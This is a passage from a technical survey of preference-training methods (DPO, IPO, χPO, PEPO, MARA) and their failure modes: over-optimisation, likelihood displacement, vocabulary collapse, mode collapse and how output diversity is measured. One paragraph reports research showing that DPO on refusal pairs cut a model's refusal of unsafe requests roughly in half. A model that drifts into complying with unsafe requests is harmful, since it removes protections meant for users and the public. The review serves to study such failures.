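A good response can also lose by chance. In Rashidinejad and Tian's second construction, the initial model is already the best available, but the data barely cover the highest-reward action, and that action happens to lose. Training then makes the model worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%. Rashidinejad and Tian bound the policy's parameters throughout, so unlike Azar and colleagues' argument, these failures do not depend on rewards growing without limit. The proofs establish that such cases exist, but not how common they are in real preference data.

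The proposed remedy, POWER-DL, combines an objective that favours responses that the data covers well with preference labels that change during training, so that untrustworthy pairs gradually stop affecting the weights. Its reported gains over DPO reach 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers.

### Falling probabilities behind a growing gap

Practitioners often monitor ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Like the losses, it depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it cannot show whether the chosen response has become more or less likely.

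There is some reason to expect the rejected response's probability to change more than the chosen one's. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, define x₁ and x₂ as π/π_ref for the chosen and rejected responses respectively. In absolute value, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to x₁ is x₂/x₁ times its derivative with respect to x₂. Once the chosen response has doubled in probability and the rejected one has halved, this factor is 1/4, so the loss is four times as sensitive to a further change in x₂ as to the same change in x₁. Feng and colleagues infer that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad responses faster than to produce good ones.

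The analysis is purely theoretical and treats the two probabilities as if training could adjust them separately. With respect to the log-probabilities, the gradient of the loss has the same magnitude for both responses. In practice, the chosen response often becomes less likely in absolute terms, which is a more severe effect than the analysis predicts.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even though training lowers the loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The displacement in the toy case is benign at the exact optimum, where C loses probability to A and B.

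To find out where the probability goes, they reduced the problem to a single prompt that presents a statement and calls for a one-token answer on whether the model agrees. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer, then with DPO on one pair of tokens at a time. The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 during DPO. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose. The same happened with IPO, as expected, since IPO fixes the gap between two log-ratios but not their level.

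The displacement arises from how a model scores tokens. Each token has an output vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. A DPO update that favours "No" over "Never" moves the state along the difference between their vectors. Their shared components cancel, presumably including much of what makes both words negative. What remains may align better with "Yes" than with "No". For longer responses, Razin and colleagues use the model's internal states to compute a similarity score for each preference pair, and the pairs with high scores contribute most to the displacement.

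Preference optimisation can undo safety training. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs intended to make it refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

One remedy is to add a supervised term, −log π(y_w|x), to the DPO loss, so that training raises the chosen response's own probability as well as its lead over the rejected response. Razin and colleagues found that this helped less than removing the pairs with high similarity scores. Filtering prevented the loss of refusals by removing the pairs that cause the problem, which the supervised term leaves in the data.

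### Vocabulary collapse in the ECHO study

*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) examines an extreme form of displacement in which a model with excellent ranking accuracy repeats one token over and over. Most of the paper's runs used losses other than DPO. The main loss scores each response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference policy, and trains the model to rank whole lists. The data were 5,383 lists of four driving decisions, ordered by the severity of their consequences.

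Llama-2-7B ranked the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. Yet within 504 training steps, almost all of its outputs had degenerated into repetitions of "textt", a token that the original model almost never used. When Li and colleagues repeated the training on 17 base-model lineages with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 14 lineages collapsed within six times the basic training budget.

The collapse occurred because training had shifted the model's final internal state by nearly the same vector at every position of every response, chosen or rejected. In four collapsing runs, the shift lowered the scores of both responses by 15 to 65 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), but it changed the gap between them by at most 2.7 nats in an average list. It therefore had little effect on the ranking loss. The output layer turned the shift into a higher score for one token,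 until that token outranked every sensible continuation.

Li and colleagues tested this by adding the vector to an untrained base model. This reproduced the collapse, while adding random vectors of the same length did not. They also subtracted half of the vector's effect on the collapsed model's token scores, which reduced the share of degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 held-out prompts.

DPO itself performed well. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, trained from its base model on UltraFeedback. The third column gives the approximate gap per token at which the loss gradient fades. The last column shows how often Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model, scored the trained model's answer higher than the base model's.

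| Loss | Training budget | Gap per token (nats) | Degenerate samples | Preferred to base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 3× | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1× | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 3× | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so a modest gap per token makes a large total gap and the gradient shrinks toward zero early. The per-token loss still collapsed when Li and colleagues added a reference policy, so the reference policy is not what protects DPO from collapse. SimPO failed differently at the basic budget. Its samples were rarely repetitive but drifted into strings of unrelated words.

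Across the study's 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback (not the 17 lineages), runs that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to produce answers that Skywork-Reward-V2 preferred less often to the base model's. The rank correlation was −0.78, and a second reward model gave −0.79. The runs differed in loss and settings, though, so the correlation largely reflects differences between harsh and gentle training recipes. It gives little reason to think that ranking accuracy and quality move in opposite directions within an ordinary DPO run. The judges were also reward models rather than people, and most settings had only one random seed. But the result is enough to rule out choosing between training recipes by ranking accuracy alone.

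The supervised term limited degenerate text more than the internal measurements suggest. In Llama-2 runs with this term on the driving lists, at three times the basic budget, 71% of the probability that training moved away from the base model's predictions still went to a single token when the model read rejected responses, but only 2% of the texts it generated were degenerate. Penalising the shared vector directly, along with using the supervised term and a correction that hides the vector from the ranking loss, prevented the concentration in all four base models that Li and colleagues treated. Pairwise accuracy on unseen lists remained between 0.94 and 0.96.

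### Over-optimisation and penalties for thin evidence

DPO can start to deteriorate before training has repeated any example, whereas ordinary overfitting builds up over repeated passes through the same data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) documented this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. They trained the models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC (a related method with a hinge loss), using seven values of β for each method.

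As the KL divergence from the reference policy grew, the win rate judged by GPT-4 first rose and then fell. Runs with a weak KL penalty often peaked a quarter of the way through the first epoch. The 1B model got worse almost immediately. IPO kept the divergence lower and was less affected, with little or no decline at 6.9B. This supports Azar and colleagues, whose own evidence came only from bandit problems. Ranking accuracy was again uninformative, since it had almost no relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC.

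The chosen responses lost probability even while the summaries were improving. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some of this decline is necessary for improvement, but that it becomes harmful beyond a certain point. They also trained a small recurrent network on one preference between two paths through a tree of choices. Even in this very simple case, gradient training with DPO, IPO or SLiC moved substantial probability to paths that were not in the data.

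For Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, the culprit is the KL penalty, which they consider too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of π/π_ref. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − 1

If the reference policy produces some response once in a billion tries and the new policy always produces it, the KL divergence is about 21 and the chi-squared divergence is about a billion.

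Their method, χPO, uses both penalties and changes one line of DPO's code, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). Making one response a thousand times as likely as under the reference policy, while another keeps its probability, takes an implicit reward gap of about 7β under DPO and about 1,006β under χPO. The χPO loss also clips the gap at a fixed limit, so widening the gap beyond that limit doesn't reduce the loss, even for a unanimous comparison.

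In return, Huang and colleagues obtain a guarantee that DPO lacks. The number of comparisons needed to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, not on how well they cover all the others. They also show that adding a supervised term to DPO does not provide this guarantee unless the set of policies the model can express is convex, which is not the case for language models.

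The guarantee for χPO assumes that the compared responses came from the reference policy. If they came from elsewhere, a policy can stay close to the reference policy without staying close to the data. Rashidinejad and Tian's first counterexample is such a case, and χPO also fails on it when β is at most 1/3. The assumption often doesn't hold in practice. UltraFeedback, for instance, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot access.

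Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, avoid that assumption by measuring disagreement within an ensemble. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a small adapter on each with a slightly more cautious DPO loss. It adjusts the adapters' probabilities to a common scale, scores each response by the lowest value any adapter gives it, and then normalises the scores. A response that wins by chance in one subset becomes more probable only under the adapter trained on that subset. If three adapters give a response adjusted values of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, its score before normalisation is 0.1.

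Computing this normalised distribution over all possible texts is infeasible, but sampling from it is possible. One member proposes a response, and the sampler accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest score any member gives it divided by the proposer's score. In the experiments, this method gave the best answers but was the slowest, because the sampler rejects many proposals when the members disagree. A faster version combines the members token by token.

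Barla and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2.0. DPO improved for the first few passes through the data and then dropped off sharply, later than in the Pythia experiments. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best version. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, given two or three members. At the best point of each run:

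| Model | PEPO, token by token | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so the differences from PEPO are unlikely to be noise. But caution about limited evidence may not fully explain them, because PEPO uses several models for each answer while the other methods use one. The theory is also further from practice than the results suggest, because it treats every prompt and response as a separate entry in a table. The number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for language. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can have such a guarantee for general models when the source of the responses is unknown.

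## Mode collapse and whether the objective asks for it

If labellers had compared every pair of responses thousands of times and training found the exact optimum, the policy could not overfit, but it might still give the same answer almost every time. Whether it does depends on the target, the distribution that optimises the objective. Under these conditions, penalised RLHF and DPO have the same target, the regularised optimum, so what follows applies to both.

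### What counts as collapse

Defining mode collapse exactly requires deciding which responses are similar enough to form a mode and how much reward makes a mode good. Let H be the entropy of the policy's probabilities on the good modes, after rescaling them to sum to one. Then exp(H) is the effective number of good modes. It is 2 when two modes split the probability evenly and 1 when one mode has all of it. A policy has collapsed if this number is far below the number of good modes that exist.

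In the toy case, each response is its own mode. If A and B are the good responses, the reference policy has an effective number of 2, because it produces them equally often.

The definition leaves out bad modes because preference training is supposed to remove them. A policy that split evenly between A and B would have lost only the bad modes, C and D, while one that split evenly between A and C would have lost B, which is good. Both would have an entropy of 0.69, compared with 1.22 for the reference policy, so a fall in total entropy is not evidence of collapse on its own.

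A policy can collapse because the objective's optimum is concentrated on a few answers, or because training fails to reach an optimum that is more spread out. At β = 1, the regularised optimum gives answer A a probability of 34.6%, so a policy that always answered A would be the result of failed training. At β = 0.01, the same policy would be almost exactly the optimum, so a better optimiser would move the policy closer to collapse.

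### Small reward differences at small β

The regularised optimum of the toy case changes with β as follows:

| β | A | B | C | D | Effective number of good modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 34.6% | 31.3% | 31.8% | 2.3% | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.008% | under 0.001% | 1.79 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.00 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 removes the ordinary and bad plots and keeps both good ones, which is mostly what one would want. Lowering it further to 0.01 also removes B, whose reward is only 0.1 below A's.

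GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyse such cases with the ratio of two responses' probabilities, in which Z cancels:

log[π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x)] = log[π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] + [r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]/β

A and B are equally likely under the reference policy, so only the second term matters. It is 0.1 at β = 1, 1 at β = 0.1 and 10 at β = 0.01, which makes A about 1.1, 2.7 and 22,000 times as likely as B. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting in reinforcement learning. At that setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes A more than 10⁴³ times as likely as B.

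These values of β are meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the target as halving β. The designer chooses that scale in mathematics or programming, where a program checks the answer, while the labellers' choice probabilities determine the scale of Bradley-Terry rewards.

In real text, a mode contains many responses. Its probability in the target is proportional to its reference probability times the average of exp(r/β) over its responses. At small β, the few highest-scoring responses dominate that average, so the target can heavily favour one of two modes that have the same reference probability and the same average reward. Suppose two such modes are plots, and the rewards of their different wordings are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first plot and 0.2 for the second. The second plot is 1.5%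 more likely than the first at β = 1, and 4.5 times as likely at β = 0.1.

### How majorities grow

The same arithmetic applies to disagreements between people. If a share p of raters prefers y to y′, the Bradley-Terry rewards of the two differ by log[p/(1 − p)]. Dividing this by β amounts to raising both shares to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the result for both RLHF and DPO:

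π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

For two responses that start out equally likely, the majority's choice ends up with these probabilities:

| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so an answer preferred by an 80% majority gets almost all of the probability. They also imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and three other answers get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the reference policy gave the four answers equal probability, the target policy at β = 0.1 would give the minimum wage answer more than 99.99%.

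The effect extends beyond opinions. In another of their examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the answer. If the model sampled methods in these proportions, at least one of ten attempts would use coordinates 99.4% of the time. At β = 0.1, with both methods equally likely at the start, the figure would be 16%.

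Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) locates the cause in the maximisation of expected reward, with the penalty merely opposing it. The toy case supports the second account, since removing the penalty gives A all of the probability. But there is a real problem with the penalty, which becomes visible when one splits it into two parts:

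−β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · H(π) + β · Σ π(y|x) log π_ref(y|x)

The first part rewards entropy, and the second rewards responses to which the reference policy assigns high probability. One coefficient, β, controls both, so raising it to increase variety also increases resemblance to the reference policy. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that β cannot be raised freely, because a high value keeps the model close to a starting point that people like less. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives the two parts separate weights.

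### Preference collapse and preference matching

Setting β to 1 removes the amplification, but the target may still not reflect the raters' preferences. In the toy case, C's higher probability under the reference policy keeps it slightly ahead of B, even though most labellers prefer B. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treat this as a bias that remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. If 70% of people prefer one of two responses and the reference policy already gives it a probability of 90%, the target at β = 1 gives it 95.5%.

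When the reference policy gives one of the responses almost no probability, so does the target, whatever people prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. Raheja and Pochhi use the same name for reward maximisation without a KL penalty. That is nearly the opposite, because the collapse Xiao and colleagues describe comes from the penalty's dependence on the reference policy.

Xiao and colleagues offer evidence that the extreme case occurs. They generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and with OPT-1.3B, and compared their probabilities. One response was often vastly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length are responsible. If so, the evidence is weaker, because a response with 100 extra tokens, each of probability 0.9, is about 38,000 times less likely than the shorter one even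 if both express the same view. A minority opinion has disappeared only if all the ways of expressing it together have almost no probability, and comparing two responses cannot establish that.

The remedy is to aim for a different target, the preference-matching policy:

π(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)) / Σ exp(r(x,y′))

Here the ratio of two responses' probabilities equals the odds that people prefer the first to the second, and the reference policy has no effect. For the toy case, this gives 41.5% for A, 37.6% for B, 15.3% for C and 5.6% for D. The bad plot gets more than twice the 2.3% it has in the regularised optimum at β = 1, because some labellers prefer it.

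Xiao and colleagues then ask which term R, added to the reward, would make this policy optimal. At the maximum of Σ π(y|x)·[r(x,y) + R(π(y|x))], the quantity r + R(π) + π·R′(π) must be the same for every response. For the preference-matching policy, r equals log π plus a constant, so

R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + constant

The solutions are R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The last two terms average to constants, so they do not affect which policy is best. The average of the remaining term, −log π, is the entropy. Therefore, the only regulariser of this form that produces matching is an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1.

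This target works badly for language because it gives some probability to every string of tokens, and nearly all strings are nonsense. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. Even if each nonsensical string had a reward 50 lower than a sensible answer, their combined probability would be around 10²⁵ times that of the answer. In practice, training OPT-1.3B with the entropy bonus raised its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's tokens are on average, to 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF.

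A conditional version applies the entropy bonus only where the reference policy's probability exceeds a threshold and uses the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, which are far above the probability of any long response, so the rule presumably operates token by token. They measured success by the KL divergence between the model's and the reward model's preferences within pairs of responses. On a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the best threshold at β = 1 reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B.

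It is unclear whether better agreement with the reward model's preferences also makes responses more varied. Entropy was lower than under standard RLHF in every setting Xiao and colleagues report, including a drop from 1.05 to 0.79 in the Llama run with a divergence of 1.57. But these figures look like averages per token, and the responses in that run were more than twice as long, so complete responses may be more or less varied.

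### The mode-seeking explanation

A popular explanation of mode collapse is that RLHF drops modes because its penalty is a reverse KL, which is mode-seeking. By this reasoning, a forward KL penalty should preserve them because it is mass-covering.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this carries over an intuition from a different problem, in which a limited model has to approximate a fixed target it cannot match. In preference training, the direction of the KL penalty changes the target itself.

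With a forward penalty, the objective is the average reward minus β · KL(π_ref‖π). If some response that the reference policy can produce has the highest reward, the optimum is

π_fwd(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (Λ − r(x,y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. There is no exponential, so a response's probability falls more gently as its reward falls. For the toy case, solving for Λ gives these targets:

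| β | Penalty | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverse KL | 34.6% | 31.3% | 31.8% | 2.3% |
| 1 | Forward KL | 34.8% | 29.6% | 31.7% | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | Reverse KL | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.008% | under 0.001% |
| 0.1 | Forward KL | 78.7% | 15.9% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | Reverse KL | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | Forward KL | 97.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

At β = 0.1, the supposedly mass-covering penalty gives the second-best answer less probability than the mode-seeking one does. It instead preserves the ordinary answer and the bad one. At β = 0.01, it keeps noticeably more of B, but A still gets 97.5% of the probability. The type of penalty matters, though not in the way the labels suggest, and its strength matters more here. On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues warn that following the gradient of this objective is not the same as minimising a forward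 KL to some target.

Their probability-ratio formula points to a second cause of narrow targets. If two responses have the same reward, the term with β vanishes, and their ratio in the target is the same as in the reference policy. This is normal in mathematics, where every correct answer typically gets a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. If the reference policy uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, so does the target, whatever the value of β. The same applies to DPO when labellers split evenly between two responses, because an even split gives them equal rewards.

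It is debatable whether this second case counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues informally call a target multimodal if all high-reward samples have high probability, and a target with a ratio of 15 to 1 does not meet that definition. But the objective did not create the imbalance. If the reference policy had used both methods equally, the target would too. Training towards such a target removes wrong answers without changing the relative proportions of right ones.

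When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, β decides which of the two wins. Two responses are equally likely in the target when

r(x,y₂) − r(x,y₁) = β · [log π_ref(y₁|x) − log π_ref(y₂|x)]

In the toy case, the target gives A and C equal probability at β = 1.09. The familiar C is more probable when β is higher, and the better A is more probable when β is lower.

The abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* changed between the first version, from October 2025, and the one published at ICLR 2026. The first version attributed mode coverage primarily to factors other than the direction of the KL. The published version calls the regulariser's role more nuanced than the usual labels imply, and says that the regulariser's type and strength, the reward and the reference policy jointly define the target. The toy figures fit this more cautious wording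 better. The published abstract is at least as strong on collapse. Both versions say that common settings "tend to" produce narrow targets, and the published one adds that the objective then induces diversity collapse whatever the training algorithm.

### Mode-anchored rewards

If the target is the problem, one solution is to adjust the rewards until the target is broad. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). They choose a threshold τ for a good response and, among the responses that reach it, pick as anchor z the one that the reference policy finds most likely. Responses below τ keep their rewards. Every response y that reaches τ gets a new one:

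r̄(x,y) = r(x,z) + β · [log π_ref(z|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

The second term gives a good response more reward the less likely it is under the reference policy. Substituting the new reward into the formula for the regularised optimum cancels π_ref(y|x), so all responses above the threshold are equally likely.

With τ = 1.5 and β = 0.1, the toy target becomes 50% A and 50% B. With τ = 0.9, C counts as good too, and A, B and C get a third each. The target therefore depends heavily on the threshold, and the method ignores differences in quality among responses above it. MARA also equalises the probabilities of individual responses rather than of modes, so if one plot has a thousand times as many acceptable wordings as another, the target makes it a thousand times as likely.

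GX-Chen and colleagues tried the method in three settings. In the simplest, Qwen2.5-3B was rewarded equally for producing a 1 or a 2 in a fixed format. Under ordinary training, all but one run ended up producing only one number, mostly 1, which the original model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced the two about equally often. The collapse under ordinary training was more extreme than the theory predicts. When rewards are equal, the target keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run that settled on 2 had moved away from its target. At least part of the collapse must therefore have arisen during training.

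The second test used open-ended chat prompts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against one reward model and scored it with another. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and the last column counts functionally different answers to the same prompt:

| Method | Score from the second reward model | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
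| Original model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version is not clearly different from the baselines. The forward-KL version does better, and its quality gain is encouraging. But every trained model, including both MARA versions, had less variety of meaning than the original model.

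In the third test, chemical language models proposed drug molecules with a fixed number of reward evaluations. Across two tasks and two thresholds, MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct high-reward molecules than REINVENT, an established method. It did not find more structures that differed broadly from one another. In one comparison, the number of such structures fell from 67 to 59, though results varied widely between runs. These results suggest that a broader target helps somewhat, but the effects on language models are much smaller than the difference between the theoretical targets.

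### Why full support is not diversity

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, argue formally that a KL penalty makes mode collapse onto a single action or a small set of actions impossible. Their system trains one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to detect them. If the reference policy gives every action some probability and β is above zero, the regularised optimum also gives every action some probability, because it multiplies the reference probability by an exponential, which is always positive.

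The theorem is correct, but it concerns only whether a probability is exactly zero. At β = 0.01, the toy target gives B a probability of 0.0045%, so B appears about once in 22,000 samples. A user who asked for a plot five times would have a 99.98% chance of getting A every time. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the best actions as the penalty's weight goes to zero.

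Full support is also a weak requirement, because a language model normally gives every text a tiny probability, even if it always repeats itself in practice. To be usefully diverse, a model must produce good alternatives within the number of samples someone will actually draw.

### When concentration is right

A policy trained to match the spread of human opinion would learn to give some wrong answers to questions that have one correct answer. Xiao and colleagues therefore want preference matching only for prompts where the response depends on opinion or taste.

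Concentration can also be right when raters disagree by mistake. Suppose one of two responses is better and each rater independently recognises it 80% of the time. If ten more raters vote for a response than against it, the odds that it is the better one are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The target at β = 0.1 gives the majority's choice the same odds, so it behaves like a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this is probably random error. They suggest this is one reason quality fell when they pushed their method towards proportional representation. Their best results came from a compromise between proportional representation and the usual target.

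If the 80% and the 20% hold settled but different views, the same target suppresses the views of a fifth of the population. A third possibility is that raters are indifferent, for example between two synonyms. Removing one of the words then makes the text more monotonous without improving it.

All three cases can produce the same percentages, so the comparisons alone may not show which one applies. Asking the same people again would help, because random errors vary between occasions while settled views mostly stay the same. A standard preference triple doesn't record who the rater was or any earlier judgement they made, so the choice of β has to depend on the prompt's purpose.

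## How much diversity preference training removes

In the toy case, the effective number of good modes can be calculated directly from the probabilities. Nobody can list every response a real language model might give, so researchers draw several samples for each prompt, often 16, and score how much they differ. How much diversity preference training appears to remove depends heavily on which score they use.

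### Scoring variety

The simplest diversity scores divide the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) by the total number of n-grams. Longer texts repeat more n-grams by chance, so a corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), divides instead by the number of distinct n-grams expected from the same number of random draws.

Embedding scores are meant to measure differences in meaning. A network such as Sentence-BERT turns each text into a vector, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. It is 0 when all samples have the same vector and close to 1 when they are unrelated. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs. For K samples, it equals exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by K, and it ranges from 1 to K. Because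 both scores use the same vectors, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

Other measures look at different things:

- Natural language inference (NLI) scores use a classifier to check whether samples imply or contradict one another.
- The entropy of next-token predictions measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, which can be high even if every sample ends up expressing the same idea. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in token predictions from variety in complete outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.
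- Counts of distinct ideas need a person or a model to decide which answers are functionally the same.
- Coverage, usually written pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct.

N-gram and embedding scores do not measure quality, so incoherent text can raise them. Suppose three models each write four five-word plots. The first writes "a widow sails home alone" twice and "a thief returns the ring" twice. The second writes the widow plot in four wordings that share no words. The third fills its four plots with 20 unrelated words. Suppose also that an embedding model places different plots 0.6 apart, rewordings of one plot 0.1 apart and strings of nonsense 0.9 apart.

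| Output | Distinct words | Average embedding distance | Distinct good plots per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plots, twice each | 45% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| One plot, four wordings | 100% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Four strings of nonsense | 100% | 0.90 | 0 |

The nonsense has the best or joint-best result on both standard scores. The last column shows what *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls effective semantic diversity, which is the share of samples that are both valid and different in meaning.

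They also use a version that compares samples in pairs, which has its own fault when applied to code. The printed formula counts a pair as different whenever one program works and the other fails. Eight copies of one working program plus eight failures would score 0.53, the same as 16 working programs split evenly between two ideas. If the experiments used this formula, it favoured models that fail about half the time.

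### Early evidence from summaries

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post had much lower n-gram and embedding diversity after PPO-based RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone. The NLI score did not differ meaningfully.

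They also took one summary from each post and measured the diversity of that set, to see whether RLHF makes a model write in the same style whatever the input. The gap was much smaller on this measure. Best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest reward, was at least as varied across posts as the supervised model on the n-gram and embedding scores. The narrowing across posts therefore cannot come from the reward model alone.

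When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty, their policies' summaries of a given post became less diverse. This fits poorly with the theory of the regularised optimum, in which a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the more varied supervised model. Their policies had probably not reached that optimum.

This study's evidence is too narrow to prove that RLHF reduces diversity in general, though people often cite it as proof. In initial tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity, perhaps because the scores suit short texts and RLHF models write longer ones. The study also tested PPO, not DPO.

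### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks diversity across the training stages of Olmo 3, a family of open models with a public checkpoint from each stage. It compares 13 checkpoints of 7 billion parameters each on 15 tasks, with 16 samples per prompt at temperature 0.6.

The checkpoints belong to three lines that all descend from one base model, which had only learned to continue text:

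- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised data were about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs followed, and then reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards and no KL penalty.
- Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their supervised data came from a wider range of sources, and DPO used about 260,000 pairs.
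- RL-Zero models skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning.

The table shows the change in embedding diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
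| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning removes the most diversity in both model lines that used it, so preference training is not the main cause of narrowing in these models. DPO's share of the loss ranges from negligible to substantial. Karouzos and colleagues think DPO removed little diversity from the Think model because two-teacher data had already made its outputs so uniform.

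Supervised training for Instruct started from the Think model after that model's own supervised stage, when diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base model's. Training on the broader data raised it to 62%, and DPO then cut it to 39%. The −38 in the table is therefore the net result of a large loss and a partial recovery. The recovery is good evidence that later training can restore variety, but it also means that comparing the two lines does not isolate the effect of narrow versus broad data.

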